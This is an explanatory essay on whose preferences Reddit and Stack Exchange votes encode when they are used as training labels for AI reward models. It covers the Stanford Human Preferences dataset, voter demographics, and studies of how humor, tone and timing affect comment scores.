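# Whose taste Reddit and Stack Exchange votes encode

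## How votes are cast and become training labels

Reddit and Stack Exchange are public websites where people ask and answer questions, and readers vote the answers up or down. Reddit, launched in 2005, hosts discussions of every kind in topic communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, one per subject. The best known is Stack Overflow, for programmers.

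Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from human judgements about which of two answers is better. Hiring people to make these judgements costs money, but AI developers can use votes for free. A researcher can take two answers to the same question, look up which one readers scored higher, and label that one as preferred. Whether the preferred answer is also more helpful depends on who voted and why.

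### Reddit: one arrow up, one arrow down

Reddit had about 130 million daily users and more than 100,000 communities in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Anyone with an account can vote once on each post or comment by clicking an up or down arrow. Reddit has no "haha" or "sad" button like Facebook's, according to Android Authority's guide to the site. An upvote can therefore mean that a reader found a comment correct or that they found it funny.

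People also disagree about what a vote means. Infinum's *Orbiting Around Reddit's Rating System* describes the intended use as upvoting what contributes to the conversation and downvoting what does not. The journal article *What Is Reddit?* defines an upvote more loosely, as a sign that the user likes the content or at least thinks others should see it. An amusing comment that adds nothing to the conversation would get a downvote under the first definition and an upvote under the second. Subreddits can add their own rules, and some disable downvotes.

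A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes give a score of 8. A comment starts with one point, so the same votes give it a score of 9. Eight upvotes and no downvotes would also give the comment a 9, so the score doesn't show how much voters disagreed. It also doesn't show how many people read the comment, since a score of 40 could come from a hundred readers or ten thousand.

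Scores then affect what later readers see. Reddit's vote-based orderings put posts and comments with higher scores nearer the top of the page, though readers can choose another order, such as newest first. According to Pew Research Center's definitions of Reddit terms, a comment with more downvotes than upvotes may be hidden, depending on a user's settings. Early votes therefore affect who sees a post or comment and can vote on it later.

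Karma is a user's running total, built from the votes on everything that user has posted. It matches the votes only roughly, because Reddit runs them through its own algorithm and also counts awards from other users. Karma does not give a user's votes more weight, but many subreddits do not let accounts post if they are too new or have too little karma. Reddit now calls these thresholds "invisible barriers" for newcomers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, reports that the company wants communities to rely less on the thresholds.

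### Stack Exchange: votes a user has to earn

On Stack Exchange, users unlock voting and other privileges by earning reputation, which the network defines as a rough measurement of how much the community trusts them. Stack Overflow (2025) gives the historical thresholds as 15 points to vote up and 125 to vote down.

Users earn reputation points mainly from other people's votes. Under the rules in Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, a help page for the company's Stack Internal product, everyone starts with 1 point. An upvote on a question or answer earns its author 10 points, and a downvote takes away 2. When the asker accepts an answer, its author gets 15. A user can earn at most 200 points a day from votes and accepted edits combined.

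On that scale, a newcomer with one accepted answer has 16 points and can vote up. A newcomer whose only points come from upvotes needs 13 of them to vote down. Voting down an answer also takes a point from the voter, while an upvote does not, so the rules tilt the totals toward approval. A user with 200 points on any one site starts with a bonus of 100 on all the others, which is enough to vote up but not down. Someone who earned those points answering questions about databases can therefore upvote an answer about physics on arrival.

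So for most of the site's history, the voters were people whose own posts earlier voters had approved of. Stack Overflow recently introduced "free votes", which let new users vote before they have earned the reputation normally required. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), a Chinese technology report, records 1,304 new questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, down from 207,000 in March 2014. Most of the questions available for training therefore come from the years when the thresholds applied in full.

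### From a reader's opinion to a label

A training label depends on several steps. Someone has to visit a thread, have an account that can vote, see an answer and bother to vote on it. Moderators have to leave the answer up. A researcher then decides which posts to collect and which answers to pair. Each step excludes some people or answers, and those that remain may not be typical.

Oberoi (2026), in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*, reports that nearly 59% of Reddit's daily visitors were logged out in the third quarter of 2026. Logged-out visitors cannot vote, so each day's votes come only from those among the other 41% or so who click an arrow. Reddit announced in October 2026 that it would move to a mainly logged-in site, starting with tests in some markets outside the US. Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*,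 adds that the homepage will stay open to everyone. The plan should raise the share of visitors who can vote, though partly by turning others away.

Votes also depend on what the voter sees. Only a few patient readers reach an answer near the bottom of a long thread. Voters can usually see the running score too, which can lead them to follow it, a tendency called herding.

A subreddit's volunteer moderators or their automated filters can also remove a post or comment. A removed answer collects no more votes, and a researcher who later copies the public page will not find its text. Reddit now uses language models for this step in a system called Rules Hub, which it tried out in around 700 communities before opening the test to more in August 2026. Moderators pick the rules that the software should enforce and decide whether it should send a comment that breaks one to a review queue, filter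 it or remove it. Hutchinson expects some wrongful removals as humans make fewer of the individual decisions.

An *audience effect* is any influence on a score that comes from who votes, what they saw or what they enjoyed, and not from how helpful the answer is. For example, the most indignant answer in a thread about tax law might win because the thread filled up with people who resent taxes. Another answer might lead because it was at the top of the page when most voters arrived. Helpfulness and audience effects both raise or lower the score, and nobody can separate them from the score alone.

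### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) is a real example of the last steps. It contains 385,563 preference pairs that Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky assembled from Reddit. Each pair has two answers to the same prompt and a label saying which one people preferred. In the dataset card, which describes the files, Stanford presents the labels as a sign of which answer is more helpful and recommends them for training models that grade AI answers. Anthropic says it also scraped Reddit for preferences, using a different method, but it did not publish the data.

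The pairs come from 18 subreddits. The team wanted communities with at least 100,000 subscribers, where posts ask something, readers value answers for their helpfulness, and answers rest on something more objective than personal experience. The subreddits on cooking, law, engineering and history fit that description well enough. The fit is less obvious for r/asksciencefiction, where people explain how invented worlds work, and r/changemyview, where they try to change a stranger's opinion. Each subreddit contributes between about 3,000 and almost 63,000 pairs.

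Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts of a subreddit. The team therefore began with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and used Reddit's own search to find the 25 posts most similar to each, which gave up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. Several filters followed:

- The post is text and not a link, dates from before 2023, carries no adult-content flag, and its author never edited it.
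- The post has a score of at least 10, and each comment a score of at least 2.
- Neither comment comes from a moderator, a deleted account or the person who asked.
- No post contributes more than 50 comments. (Even 50 comments could form 1,225 pairs.)

These choices favor posts that drew many votes and replies, and exclude a question with three votes and one careful reply. The minimum comment score also excludes any comment that readers voted down to 1 or lower, so it can't appear even as the losing half of a pair. The data therefore contain comments that a community liked to different degrees, but almost none that it rejected.

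The final rule counts comment A as preferred to comment B only if A was posted later and still scored higher. Early comments collect votes for longer, so a high score may reflect a head start. The card's introduction gives the rule correctly, but its list of filters has the order backwards, requiring A to have been posted no later than B. The data confirm the introduction's version, because the "seconds_difference" field, which gives the number of seconds by which the preferred comment followed the other one, is never negative.

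Suppose someone asks r/askculinary why the crust of a home-baked loaf goes soft overnight and gets five comments. The scores and times in this example are invented.

| Comment | Posted | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line joke | 09:30 | 300 | In no pair: highest score, but earliest |
| Short, correct tip | 10:00 | 40 | Loses to the long story |
| Long story about a family bakery, with the same tip inside | 12:00 | 90 | Beats the short tip |
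| Careful correction of the tip | 14:00 | 12 | In no pair: later than the others, but lower |
| Bare link | 15:00 | 1 | Dropped: score below 2 |

The five comments could make ten pairs, but only one is kept. Its record has a seconds_difference of 7,200 and a score ratio of 2.25, and it marks the long story as the preferred answer.

Without the rule, the joke would have beaten every other comment. But a comment that comes first and stays ahead can never enter a pair, so the rule also excludes quick, excellent answers. Perhaps nobody in the thread ever compared the story with the tip. Some people upvoted one, some people upvoted the other, and the label is based on the two totals. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that the card uses for comparison, each label comes from an individual who judged two machine-written replies. In SHP it comes from a crowd, and some of those people may have voted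 only because they liked the bakery.

Stanford warns that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and come mostly from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. It also warns that the preferred answer is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources; r/askhistorians, where moderators are strict and readers expect citations, is an exception. Voters can see earlier scores and are influenced by them, so the labels may differ from what the same people would have chosen independently. Stanford advises against using SHP to teach a model what is harmful, because the team did not set out to collect toxic content.

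A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange data. It holds between one and ten million records, with Reddit and Stack Exchange in separate folders. The Stack Exchange half uses similar but looser filters. Scores start from 0, a post needs only 5 points, and an answer can have any score except 0. This half includes answers with negative scores, on the theory that Stack Exchange voters downvote answers more for being wrong than for being nasty. It therefore keeps some of the disapproval that the Reddit filters remove.

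### What a reward model learns from the pairs

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give any answer a number that predicts how much people will prefer it. The usual way to connect the numbers to the labels is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the number the model gives to answer A, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal numbers give a probability of 50%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both numbers doesn't change it.

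In the bread thread, an untrained model might give the short tip 0.9 and the long story 0.4. The story's number minus the tip's is −0.5, which the formula converts to about a 38% chance that the story wins. But the story is labeled the winner, so training adjusts the model to raise the story's number and lower the tip's. Once the story leads by 0.8, its chance is 69% and the error is much smaller. Repeating this over hundreds of thousands of pairs produces a model that can also rate answers no one has voted on. Models trained on SHP pick the higher-scored comment in roughly 73% of new pairs.

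The model gets two texts and a winner, with no separate measure of helpfulness, and any feature of the text that helps predict the winner reduces the error. If answers of one kind beat answers of another kind in a share p of their pairs, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). For example, if jokes beat equally helpful plain answers 60% of the time, the best fit gives the joke a bonus of ln(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.4. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what developers turn to when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Training on preference pairs therefore involves no answer key that could show that the bonus is a mistake.

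Developers use the reward model's scores to train assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A bonus of 0.4 for joking therefore consistently pushes the assistant toward jokes.

However, some audience effects influence the labels but not which writing styles the reward model learns to prefer, because its only input is the text. That input leaves out when a comment was posted, how many people saw it and what score they saw beside it. If an early upvote lifts a comment for reasons unrelated to its wording, the labels get noisier and the differences between the model's rewards shrink, but over many pairs no style of writing benefits. The model can still learn a crowd's fondness for jokes, because jokes are part of the text.

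## Surveys and vote records: who does the voting

Surveys can describe a site's users, and vote records can show how unevenly those users vote. Neither fully describes the voters, because the surveys below did not link respondents to their votes and the vote records identify people only by username.

### Who uses Reddit

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,022 American adults, 26% said they ever use Reddit (Gottfried and Park, 2025, *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*). The figure was 18% in 2021, but part of the rise may be due to Pew's switch from phone interviews to a mix of web, mail and phone.

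Reddit use rises with education. About 40% of college graduates use it, against 28% of people with some college education and 15% of those with a high school education or less. Adults under 30 use it far more than older people do, and Democrats use it more than Republicans do. Men use it more than women do, 29% to 23%, according to JCK, a jewelry trade magazine that reported Pew's breakdown.

Even the overall 26% depends on how the pollster finds people. Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* puts the share at 45%, from a nearly identical question that 1,509 adults answered a few weeks after Pew finished. The margin of error is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the gap, but recruitment might. Pew's contractor wrote to randomly chosen addresses and later mailed a paper questionnaire to households that had not replied, and almost half of the respondents answered on paper.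 Verasight used a panel recruited partly through online targeting. People who join such panels probably spend more time online and so are more likely to have used Reddit. Pew's 26% is probably closer to the truth, although its response rate was only 29%. Both surveys leave out everyone under 18, including many of the people who vote in r/teenagers.

### Why the share of men varies

Pew's figures for men and women imply that men make up about 55% of the American adults who ever use Reddit. Other surveys find a larger majority, mainly because the users they count are more active. Men make up 63% of people who use the site at least several times a week, according to *Reddit's Power Users Could Be a Great Audience For B2B Brands* (He, 2025), an analysis for the polling company Morning Consult. These frequent users are also more likely than other Americans to earn over $100,000 a year, and 42%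 are millennials.

YouGov's *Reaching Redditors Report* (2023) separates posters, who post, comment or send a direct message on Reddit at least once a week, from lurkers, who visit every week but do any of those things less than once a month. Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025) gives a figure for people who regularly get news on Reddit.

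| Group of US users | Share who are men | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ever use Reddit, 2025 | about 55% (calculated) | JCK, from Pew's survey |
| Weekly lurkers, 2023 | 57% | YouGov |
| All weekly users, 2023 | 61% | YouGov |
| Use it at least several times a week, 2024–25 | 63% | He, for Morning Consult |
| Weekly posters, 2023 | 67% | YouGov |
| Regularly get news there, 2025 | 67% | Pew Research Center |

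Different companies ran these surveys in different years, so a two-point gap between them means little. But YouGov's 10-point gap between lurkers and posters comes from a single source, and it suggests that people who post on Reddit are more heavily male than those who only read it.

Voters probably fall somewhere between the two. Voting takes less effort than commenting, so many people YouGov would count as lurkers may still vote. If voters do fall in between, men would cast around 60% of the votes from American users, assuming male and female voters vote equally often. These surveys have no data on how often each group votes.

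Birchall (2026) reports that more than half of Reddit's users in Britain are women, in *Reddit COO targets 1 billion users*, a profile of the company's chief operating officer, Jen Wong. Birchall does not say who counted them or how often a person must visit to count as a user. The claim differs from the American figures but is compatible with them, since it concerns another country and may include many occasional readers. It does not show that women cast half the votes, even in Britain.

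American surveys also miss most of the site's audience. PPC Land reports that 53.2 million people in the United States used Reddit on an average day in the second quarter of 2026, 41% of all daily users. Britain has the second-largest group of users, and the rest live in countries that none of these surveys cover.

The votes in Stanford's SHP dataset also came from an earlier group of users, since all of its posts date from before 2023. Pew Research Center (2013) found that 15% of male internet users aged 18 to 29 used Reddit, compared with 5% of women that age. In another early Pew survey, when only 4% of American adults used the site, 71% of those who got news there were men and 59% were under 30. By August 2025, men still made up 67% of Reddit's regular news users, but only 39% were under 30. So the voters behind SHP were probably younger than Reddit's users today, and perhaps slightly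 more male.

### Who answers Stack Overflow's survey

Stack Overflow's annual developer survey for 2025 used 49,009 responses from 177 countries, after excluding about 15,000 others (Stack Overflow, 2025). That is almost ten times as many people as Pew surveyed, but these respondents volunteered, whereas Pew chose households at random. Most came through messages on the site, blog posts, newsletters, banner ads and social media. Stack Overflow acknowledges that its most engaged users were more likely to notice the invitations. An advertising campaign on Reddit brought in less than 2% of the responses.

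Survey respondents come from many countries, which shows how far the site reaches but not what share of its votes comes from each country. A developer in Brazil who visits Stack Overflow every day would see several survey invitations, but one who reads it through a search engine might never see any.

Earlier editions also asked about gender. OECD.AI's *Stack Overflow Survey*, a guide to the data, explains how to break down the responses by gender, age and country from 2015 onward, except in 2017, when the survey had no age question. It advises caution in comparing years because the questions and the number of respondents changed. According to the guide, about 70,000 people took part each year, while more than 100 million visited the site every month, so fewer than one visitor in a thousand responded.

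A survey that reaches mostly engaged users may represent voters better than a random sample of visitors would. For most of the site's history, users had to earn the right to vote, so a typical voter was more involved than a typical visitor. But some respondents may never have voted, and a survey of developers can't show who votes on Stack Exchange's sites for physics or cooking.

### A record of individual votes

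Logged-out visitors, who cannot vote, have been a growing share of Reddit's audience. PPC Land reports that in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the number of logged-out daily visitors rose 27%, while logged-in visitors rose 7%, to 52.6 million. The logged-out share may now shrink. According to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, Reddit has warned that daily visitors could fall by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter because search engines are sending it less traffic. If the people it loses mostly read one page and leave, the number of voters may hardly change.

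Logged-in users also vote at different rates. Reddit used to prominently offer a setting called "make my votes public", which still works for people who find it on the old version of their profile page. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) used votes from accounts that had turned it on to train a system that predicts whether chosen members of a community would upvote a post. It used 1,966,122 votes on 518,798 posts, or 4.4% of the votes collected from these accounts.

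They found that 74% of the votes were upvotes and that the most active 10% of users cast 86% of all votes. At that rate, if 100 people cast 1,000 votes, the ten busiest would cast 86 each on average, and the other ninety would cast fewer than two each.

Each account gets only one vote per post, so heavy voters gain influence by voting on many more posts. In a large dataset, a small group of regulars may affect thousands of labels, far more than occasional voters do. The average user's age and sex are therefore a poor guide to who casts the average vote. If men were 55% of users but 75% of the busiest tenth, and that tenth cast 86% of the votes, most votes would come from a much more male group than the surveys suggest. The Cura data do not record users' sex, so they cannot be used to check this.

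The figures also come with several limits:

- **The accounts volunteered.** Their owners had to find a setting and be willing to let strangers see how they voted. Casual users may never have looked for it, and people with unpopular or embarrassing tastes had a reason to leave it off. Such people could vote less often than the volunteers, or more harshly.
- **The votes are on posts, not comments.** SHP relies on comment scores. A person can vote on a post from its title alone, but usually has to open the thread to vote on a comment, so comment voters may be a smaller and more patient group.
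- **The sample covers only 18 subreddits.** These deal with politics, jokes, science, gender and sexuality, and teenage life. SHP also happens to cover 18, but the two lists have none in common. Someone who votes every day in r/askculinary but only once in r/science would look like a rare voter in Cura's sample.

The exact percentages may therefore not apply to the comments in SHP. Even if the imbalance were less extreme, a minority would still cast most of the votes. The 86% also excludes everyone who never voted, so votes are spread even more unevenly across all Reddit users.

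### How a dataset changes the electorate

Researchers who build a dataset from votes also decide which forums to include and how much weight to give each. SHP draws far more pairs from some subreddits than from others. The shares below are calculated from Stanford's published counts.

| Subreddit | Preference pairs | Share of SHP |
|---|---|---|
| r/askengineers | 62,888 | 16.3% |
| r/askculinary | 50,367 | 13.1% |
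| r/askbaking | 47,647 | 12.4% |
| r/changemyview | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| r/askacademia | 35,253 | 9.1% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 32,945 | 8.5% |
| r/legaladvice | 23,287 | 6.0% |
| r/askdocs | 7,219 | 1.9% |
| r/askhistorians | 3,541 | 0.9% |

Cooking and baking supply a quarter of the pairs in SHP, and the five largest subreddits supply 62%. There are more than four times as many pairs about fictional worlds as about medical questions. A reward model trained on the whole dataset is therefore trained far more on the preferences of cooks and engineers than on those of people who read historians' answers.

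These shares depend heavily on how many comments each post kept after filtering, and do not match the number of voters. A post with 4 usable comments can produce up to 6 pairs, while one with 20 can produce up to 190. As more people answer the same question, a subreddit's influence therefore grows much faster than its number of answers. Unless developers adjust for vote counts, a pair decided by a few dozen votes also counts as much in training as one decided by thousands. Stanford suggests limiting the number of pairs from any one post, which would reduce the influence of the busiest threads.

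The site-wide surveys don't show who votes in SHP's subreddits, and Stanford states that demographic information for the individual subreddits is not available. Voters may be mostly women in r/askbaking and almost all men in r/askengineers, or both groups may be close to the Reddit average. To apply Pew's or Morning Consult's percentages to SHP, we would have to assume that the people who vote in these subreddits are typical of everyone who visits Reddit.

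### When an unbalanced electorate changes a label

Even a very unbalanced electorate produces the same labels as a balanced one if its groups like the same answers. To see how much the balance could matter, suppose that every voter upvotes one of two answers, A or B. If a share m of the voters are men, then:

Support for A = m × (men's support) + (1 − m) × (women's support)

Say that 44% of men and 60% of women prefer A. These numbers are invented.

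| Share of voters who are men | Support for A | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.0% | A preferred |
| 55% | 51.2% | A preferred |
| 67% | 49.3% | B preferred |

Changing the voters from half men to 67% men reverses the label only because the vote was close. When men and women differ by 16 points, that change moves the total by less than 3 points. An answer that 70% of each group prefers would win under any split. The same calculation applies to age, education, nationality and how often people vote.

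The Cura study offers some evidence of how differently groups vote. It used a model to predict which r/teenagers posts would be favored by members who were also active in r/Feminism, r/MensRights, r/LesbianActually or r/gay. The selections differed sharply. The r/Feminism group's included a reminder that the subreddit is not a dating app, while the r/MensRights group's included a story about a crush who laughed at the poster's offer to be her boyfriend. In a separate experiment, people could tell which group had shaped a selection.

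This shows that the choice of voters can change which posts win, but it probably exaggerates how often that happens. The researchers displayed posts that one group liked much more than the others did. They also defined the groups by membership in communities with strong views, such as r/Feminism, whose members don't represent women in general.

In a broader test, assuming that a person would vote with the majority of other voters was right 65.9% of the time. The Cura model, which used the person's voting history as well as the post and other people's votes, was right 82% of the time. Part of that improvement could come from using the post, but the result fits the idea that people have stable tastes that the total score hides. Those tastes may matter more for some questions than others. Men and women have less reason to disagree about how to keep a crust crisp than about a joke on dating,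 so the same gender imbalance among voters could change many labels in r/changemyview and very few in r/askbaking.

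## Score-prediction studies: humor, informality and timing

Researchers can learn something about voters' tastes by measuring features of each comment, such as its length or tone, and checking which features go with higher scores. They have to compare comments within the same thread, because a dull comment on a popular post can outscore a brilliant one on a post few people saw.

Score-prediction studies find correlations. If comments with slang score higher, voters may like slang, or the people who use it may also be funnier or more experienced. A reward model learns the pattern either way. None of the studies below measures helpfulness separately, so they can show that voters reward a style but not that the style led them to favor a less helpful answer.

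### Early studies of timing, relevance and tone

For *Talking to the crowd*, Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015) collected a few weeks of threads from six subreddits, including r/askscience, r/politics and r/AskMen. Most comments on Reddit attracted little attention, and slightly more than half still had the starting score of 1.

The researchers trained a program to pick, from ten comments posted consecutively in the same thread, the one that ended up with the highest score. The comments shared a topic and were almost equally old, so differences in wording were easier to detect. The averages below are calculated from the results for each subreddit.

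| What the program could use | Correct picks, average of six subreddits |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 17.5% |
| Timing and place in the thread | 24.9% |
| Timing, place, wording and author | 26.6% |

A random guess is right more than one time in ten because comments often tie for first place. Adding wording and author information to the program gained less than 2 points, and it made the picks worse in r/AskMen and r/worldnews. In the other four subreddits, the picks improved when the program considered how informative a comment looked (judging by its length, names and links) and how closely it matched the post.

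The features people could program in 2015 probably missed most of what voters respond to, though it may instead be that voters care little about wording. The program was right 59.1% of the time when choosing between two comments, while language models trained on SHP are right about 73% of the time. The comparison is rough because SHP's pairs come from other subreddits and leave out unpopular comments.

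Jaech and colleagues also found that downvoted comments are easier to identify than high-scoring ones. Their program distinguished positive scores from negative ones 79.6% of the time, but high scores from middling ones only 61.7% of the time. SHP contains almost no downvoted comments, so a reward model trained on it has to learn from the harder distinction.

The person with the strongest record of high-scoring comments wrote the top comment in 9.3% of r/askscience threads and only 0.3% of r/politics threads, so votes don't simply follow well-known names.

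Horne, Adalı and Sikdar (2017), in *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions*, studied 582,000 comments from 2013 across 11 subreddits. They predicted each comment's score from its features, then ranked the comments in each thread by predicted score. They measured a comment's relevance by comparing its rarest words with those in the post. Their sentiment features covered positive and negative emotion, certainty and how subjective a comment sounded.

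| Features used | Top comment picked correctly, average | Lowest and highest subreddit |
|---|---|---|
| Timing alone | 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Timing and relevance | 47% | 25% and 65% |
| Timing and sentence content (length, readability, word types) | 51% | 19% and 65% |
| Timing and sentiment | 58% | 25% and 72% |
| All of these | 52% | 19% and 64% |

These percentages are much higher than those of Jaech and colleagues, but the task was often easier. The sample averaged only about five comments per thread before the researchers dropped threads with fewer than five, and picking the best of six comments is easier than picking the best of ten.

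The zeros for timing in all 11 subreddits suggest a fault in the timing model, since even random picks would sometimes be right. They don't show that voters ignore timing. When Horne and colleagues compared the top tenth of comments with the bottom half, timing did matter. Later comments did better in r/AskReddit, r/science, r/4chan and r/news, and earlier ones did better in the other seven. The study is good evidence that tone and relevance predict scores, but only weak evidence that they predict scores better than timing does.

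Relevance was the only feature associated with higher scores in every subreddit. This is only partly reassuring, because although an answer has to address the question to be helpful, a joke about the question can also share its rarest words.

Neither study measured humor directly. The nearest measure was how closely a comment's vocabulary matched the subreddit's usual language. In the expert subreddits, high-scoring comments matched it less. Horne and colleagues suggest that recycled memes and jokes may do badly there, but they think it more likely that expert readers value new information.

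### Finding features without choosing them first

Researchers who choose which features to measure in advance can miss ones that voters like, such as jokes. To avoid this, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) built a method in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that finds the features first and names them afterwards. They applied it to seven preference datasets, including SHP-2.

An embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as numbers, turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers. The researchers subtract one list from the other, which gives 1,536 differences that no human can interpret. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to reconstruct the 1,536 differences from only 32 numbers, of which about four on average can be nonzero. Because of this limit, each of the 32 numbers tends to represent a single recurring kind of difference between answers. In the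 bread thread, one number might be high because the first answer tells a story and the second gives a tip. If the answers were swapped, that number would be negative.

To name each of the 32 features, a language model reads five pairs of answers in which that feature's number is especially large and describes how the answers differ, for example "uses informal or slang language". Another language model then reads 300 new pairs and marks which answer fits the name better. The researchers keep the name only if these marks correlate with the original numbers. For the Reddit data, 25 of the 32 features passed.

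**Relating the differences to votes.** For each named feature, the researchers fit this formula to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair and ℓ is the difference in word count. The fitted number β measures how strongly the feature predicts the winner when length stays the same, γ does the same for length, and α is a constant. Without ℓ, β would include some of the effect of length for any feature that is common in long answers.

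The researchers then convert β into a win-rate change. A change of +10 means that an answer's chance of winning is 10 percentage points higher if it has more of the feature than its rival, rather than less. If the two answers are equally long, its win rate is about 55% instead of 45%.

Movva and colleagues kept a Reddit pair only if the winner had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. They capped each subreddit at 1,000 pairs, so r/askengineers has no more influence here than any other large subreddit. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because correctness might decide those votes and embeddings probably don't capture it.

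### What won on Reddit

The table shows nine of the 25 Reddit features. The last two columns are calculated from the win-rate changes, and the reward bonus uses the formula ln(p / (1 − p)) from the section on reward models.

| The answer... | Win-rate change | Approximate win rate | Reward bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives concise, direct advice | +31 | 65.5% | 0.64 |
| Gives a long explanation or personal anecdote | +29 | 64.5% | 0.60 |
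| Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of actionable guidance | +10 | 55% | 0.20 |
| Is definitive and unqualified | +8 | 54% | 0.16 |
| Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 53.5% | 0.14 |
| Gives general advice, not personal anecdotes | +7 | 53.5% | 0.14 |
| Makes a joke or one-liner instead of giving guidance | +3 | 51.5% | 0.06 |
| Makes a curt, dismissive quip with no advice | −3 | 48.5% | −0.06 |
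| Gives a brief reply without substance | −12 | 44% | −0.24 |

Direct advice has the largest effect, so Reddit voters reward something close to helpfulness. But they also prefer anecdotes and encouragement to guidance the asker could act on. A reward model that learned exactly these preferences would score an answer 0.20 higher for offering an anecdote or encouragement instead of actionable guidance.

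The evidence on jokes is weaker. Their bonus of 0.06 is far below the 0.4 in the invented example earlier, and it may be a chance result. Only 12 of the 25 features passed the significance test, and exactly 12 changed the win rate by 6 points or more in either direction, so the joke feature, at 3 points, probably did not pass. The quip feature has an equal and opposite effect, which suggests that voters may distinguish jokes that entertain the thread's readers from jokes that dismiss the asker.

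SHP's rule that the winner must be the later comment could also hide some of the reward for humor. One-liners take seconds to write, so jokes may tend to arrive early. If they do, the rule excludes the most successful ones but keeps early jokes that flopped. Reddit's voters may then favor jokes by more than the 3 points measured here, although a reward model trained on these pairs would learn only the preference the pairs contain.

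Some of the feature names are hard to reconcile. Voters seem to favor both concise advice and long explanations, and both anecdotes and advice without them. A short name can't capture everything a feature responds to, so Movva and colleagues recommend treating the names as starting points and reading the underlying examples. They also checked the method on another dataset, Community Alignment, where people had written down why they chose an answer. About 60% of those explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones.

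The features also leave out part of what decides Reddit votes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.717 at predicting the winners, while a reward model trained on the same data scored 0.833. So the features account for about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and the rest comes from something else in the text.

### The same styles with other judges

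To see whether Reddit's preferences are unusual, Movva and colleagues had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same 12 features. The datasets were Reddit, Community Alignment, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, PRISM and LMArena. In PRISM, people discussed values and contentious topics with 21 language models and ranked the replies. LMArena collects votes from people comparing chatbots online.

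Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while in PRISM a dislike of that tone was the largest effect of all. Reddit's voters also liked critical answers that stressed harms and bad consequences, but Community Alignment's annotators disliked such answers.

Analyzing each dataset separately shows similar contrasts. In HH-RLHF, a neutral tone without profanity had a win-rate change of +14. In PRISM, a neutral, formal tone had a change of +9. Stating definitive opinions had a change of −8 in PRISM, while definitive answers had a change of +8 on Reddit.

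Reddit's voters and the annotators judged different answers, so the results don't show that the voters have more frivolous tastes. People wrote the Reddit comments, while machines wrote the replies in HH-RLHF and PRISM, and the machines' jokes may have been worse. A chatbot's personal anecdotes are also false, because the events never happened to it. The topics differed too, since PRISM's annotators often asked about subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke would annoy many people on Reddit as well.

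Developers commonly combine these datasets, so the contrast still matters. Training on Reddit pairs raises the reward for an informal answer, and training on PRISM pairs lowers it. The final model's tone therefore depends partly on how many pairs come from each source, and developers may have chosen those numbers for unrelated reasons.

### Formal comments can score higher too

A larger analysis of Reddit votes seems to contradict these results. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, the site's AI search tool. They drew 10,000 questions from 20 subreddits that offer advice and support on subjects such as money, health, law and relationships. They collected the full threads the tool found for these questions, with 14.68 million comments in total.

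As part of the audit, the researchers used ten measures of language to test which kinds went with a higher score ranking among comments in the same thread. Voters favored formal comments and slightly favored negative emotion and toxicity. They disfavored positive emotion and what the researchers call experiential voice, which combines first-person and other personal pronouns, a focus on the past, and words for feeling and perceiving.

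The preference for negative emotion fits Movva and colleagues' finding that Reddit users prefer critical comments. The results on formality and personal experience are the opposite of theirs.

| | Movva and colleagues | Goyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comments compared | Two answers to one post | Comments throughout a thread, including replies to other comments |
| Scores included | Winner has at least 10 upvotes and twice the loser's total | Any score, including negative ones |
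| How they measured personal experience | A difference between answers that a language model named | How often certain types of words appear |
| Personal experience | Favored when it replaces guidance | Disfavored |
| Tone | Informal favored | Formal favored |

The choice of comments could explain much of the disagreement. In the threads that Goyal and colleagues collected, 53% of comments replied directly to the post. The rest replied to other comments, often deep in the thread, where few people vote. A reply from the asker such as "Thank you, I feel so much better!" is personal, positive and informal, but unlikely to get many upvotes. SHP excludes comments by the asker. When Goyal and colleagues analyzed which comments the search tool selects, the penalty for positive emotion almost vanished once they looked only at direct replies. They did not report the same check for votes, but the result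 may be similar.

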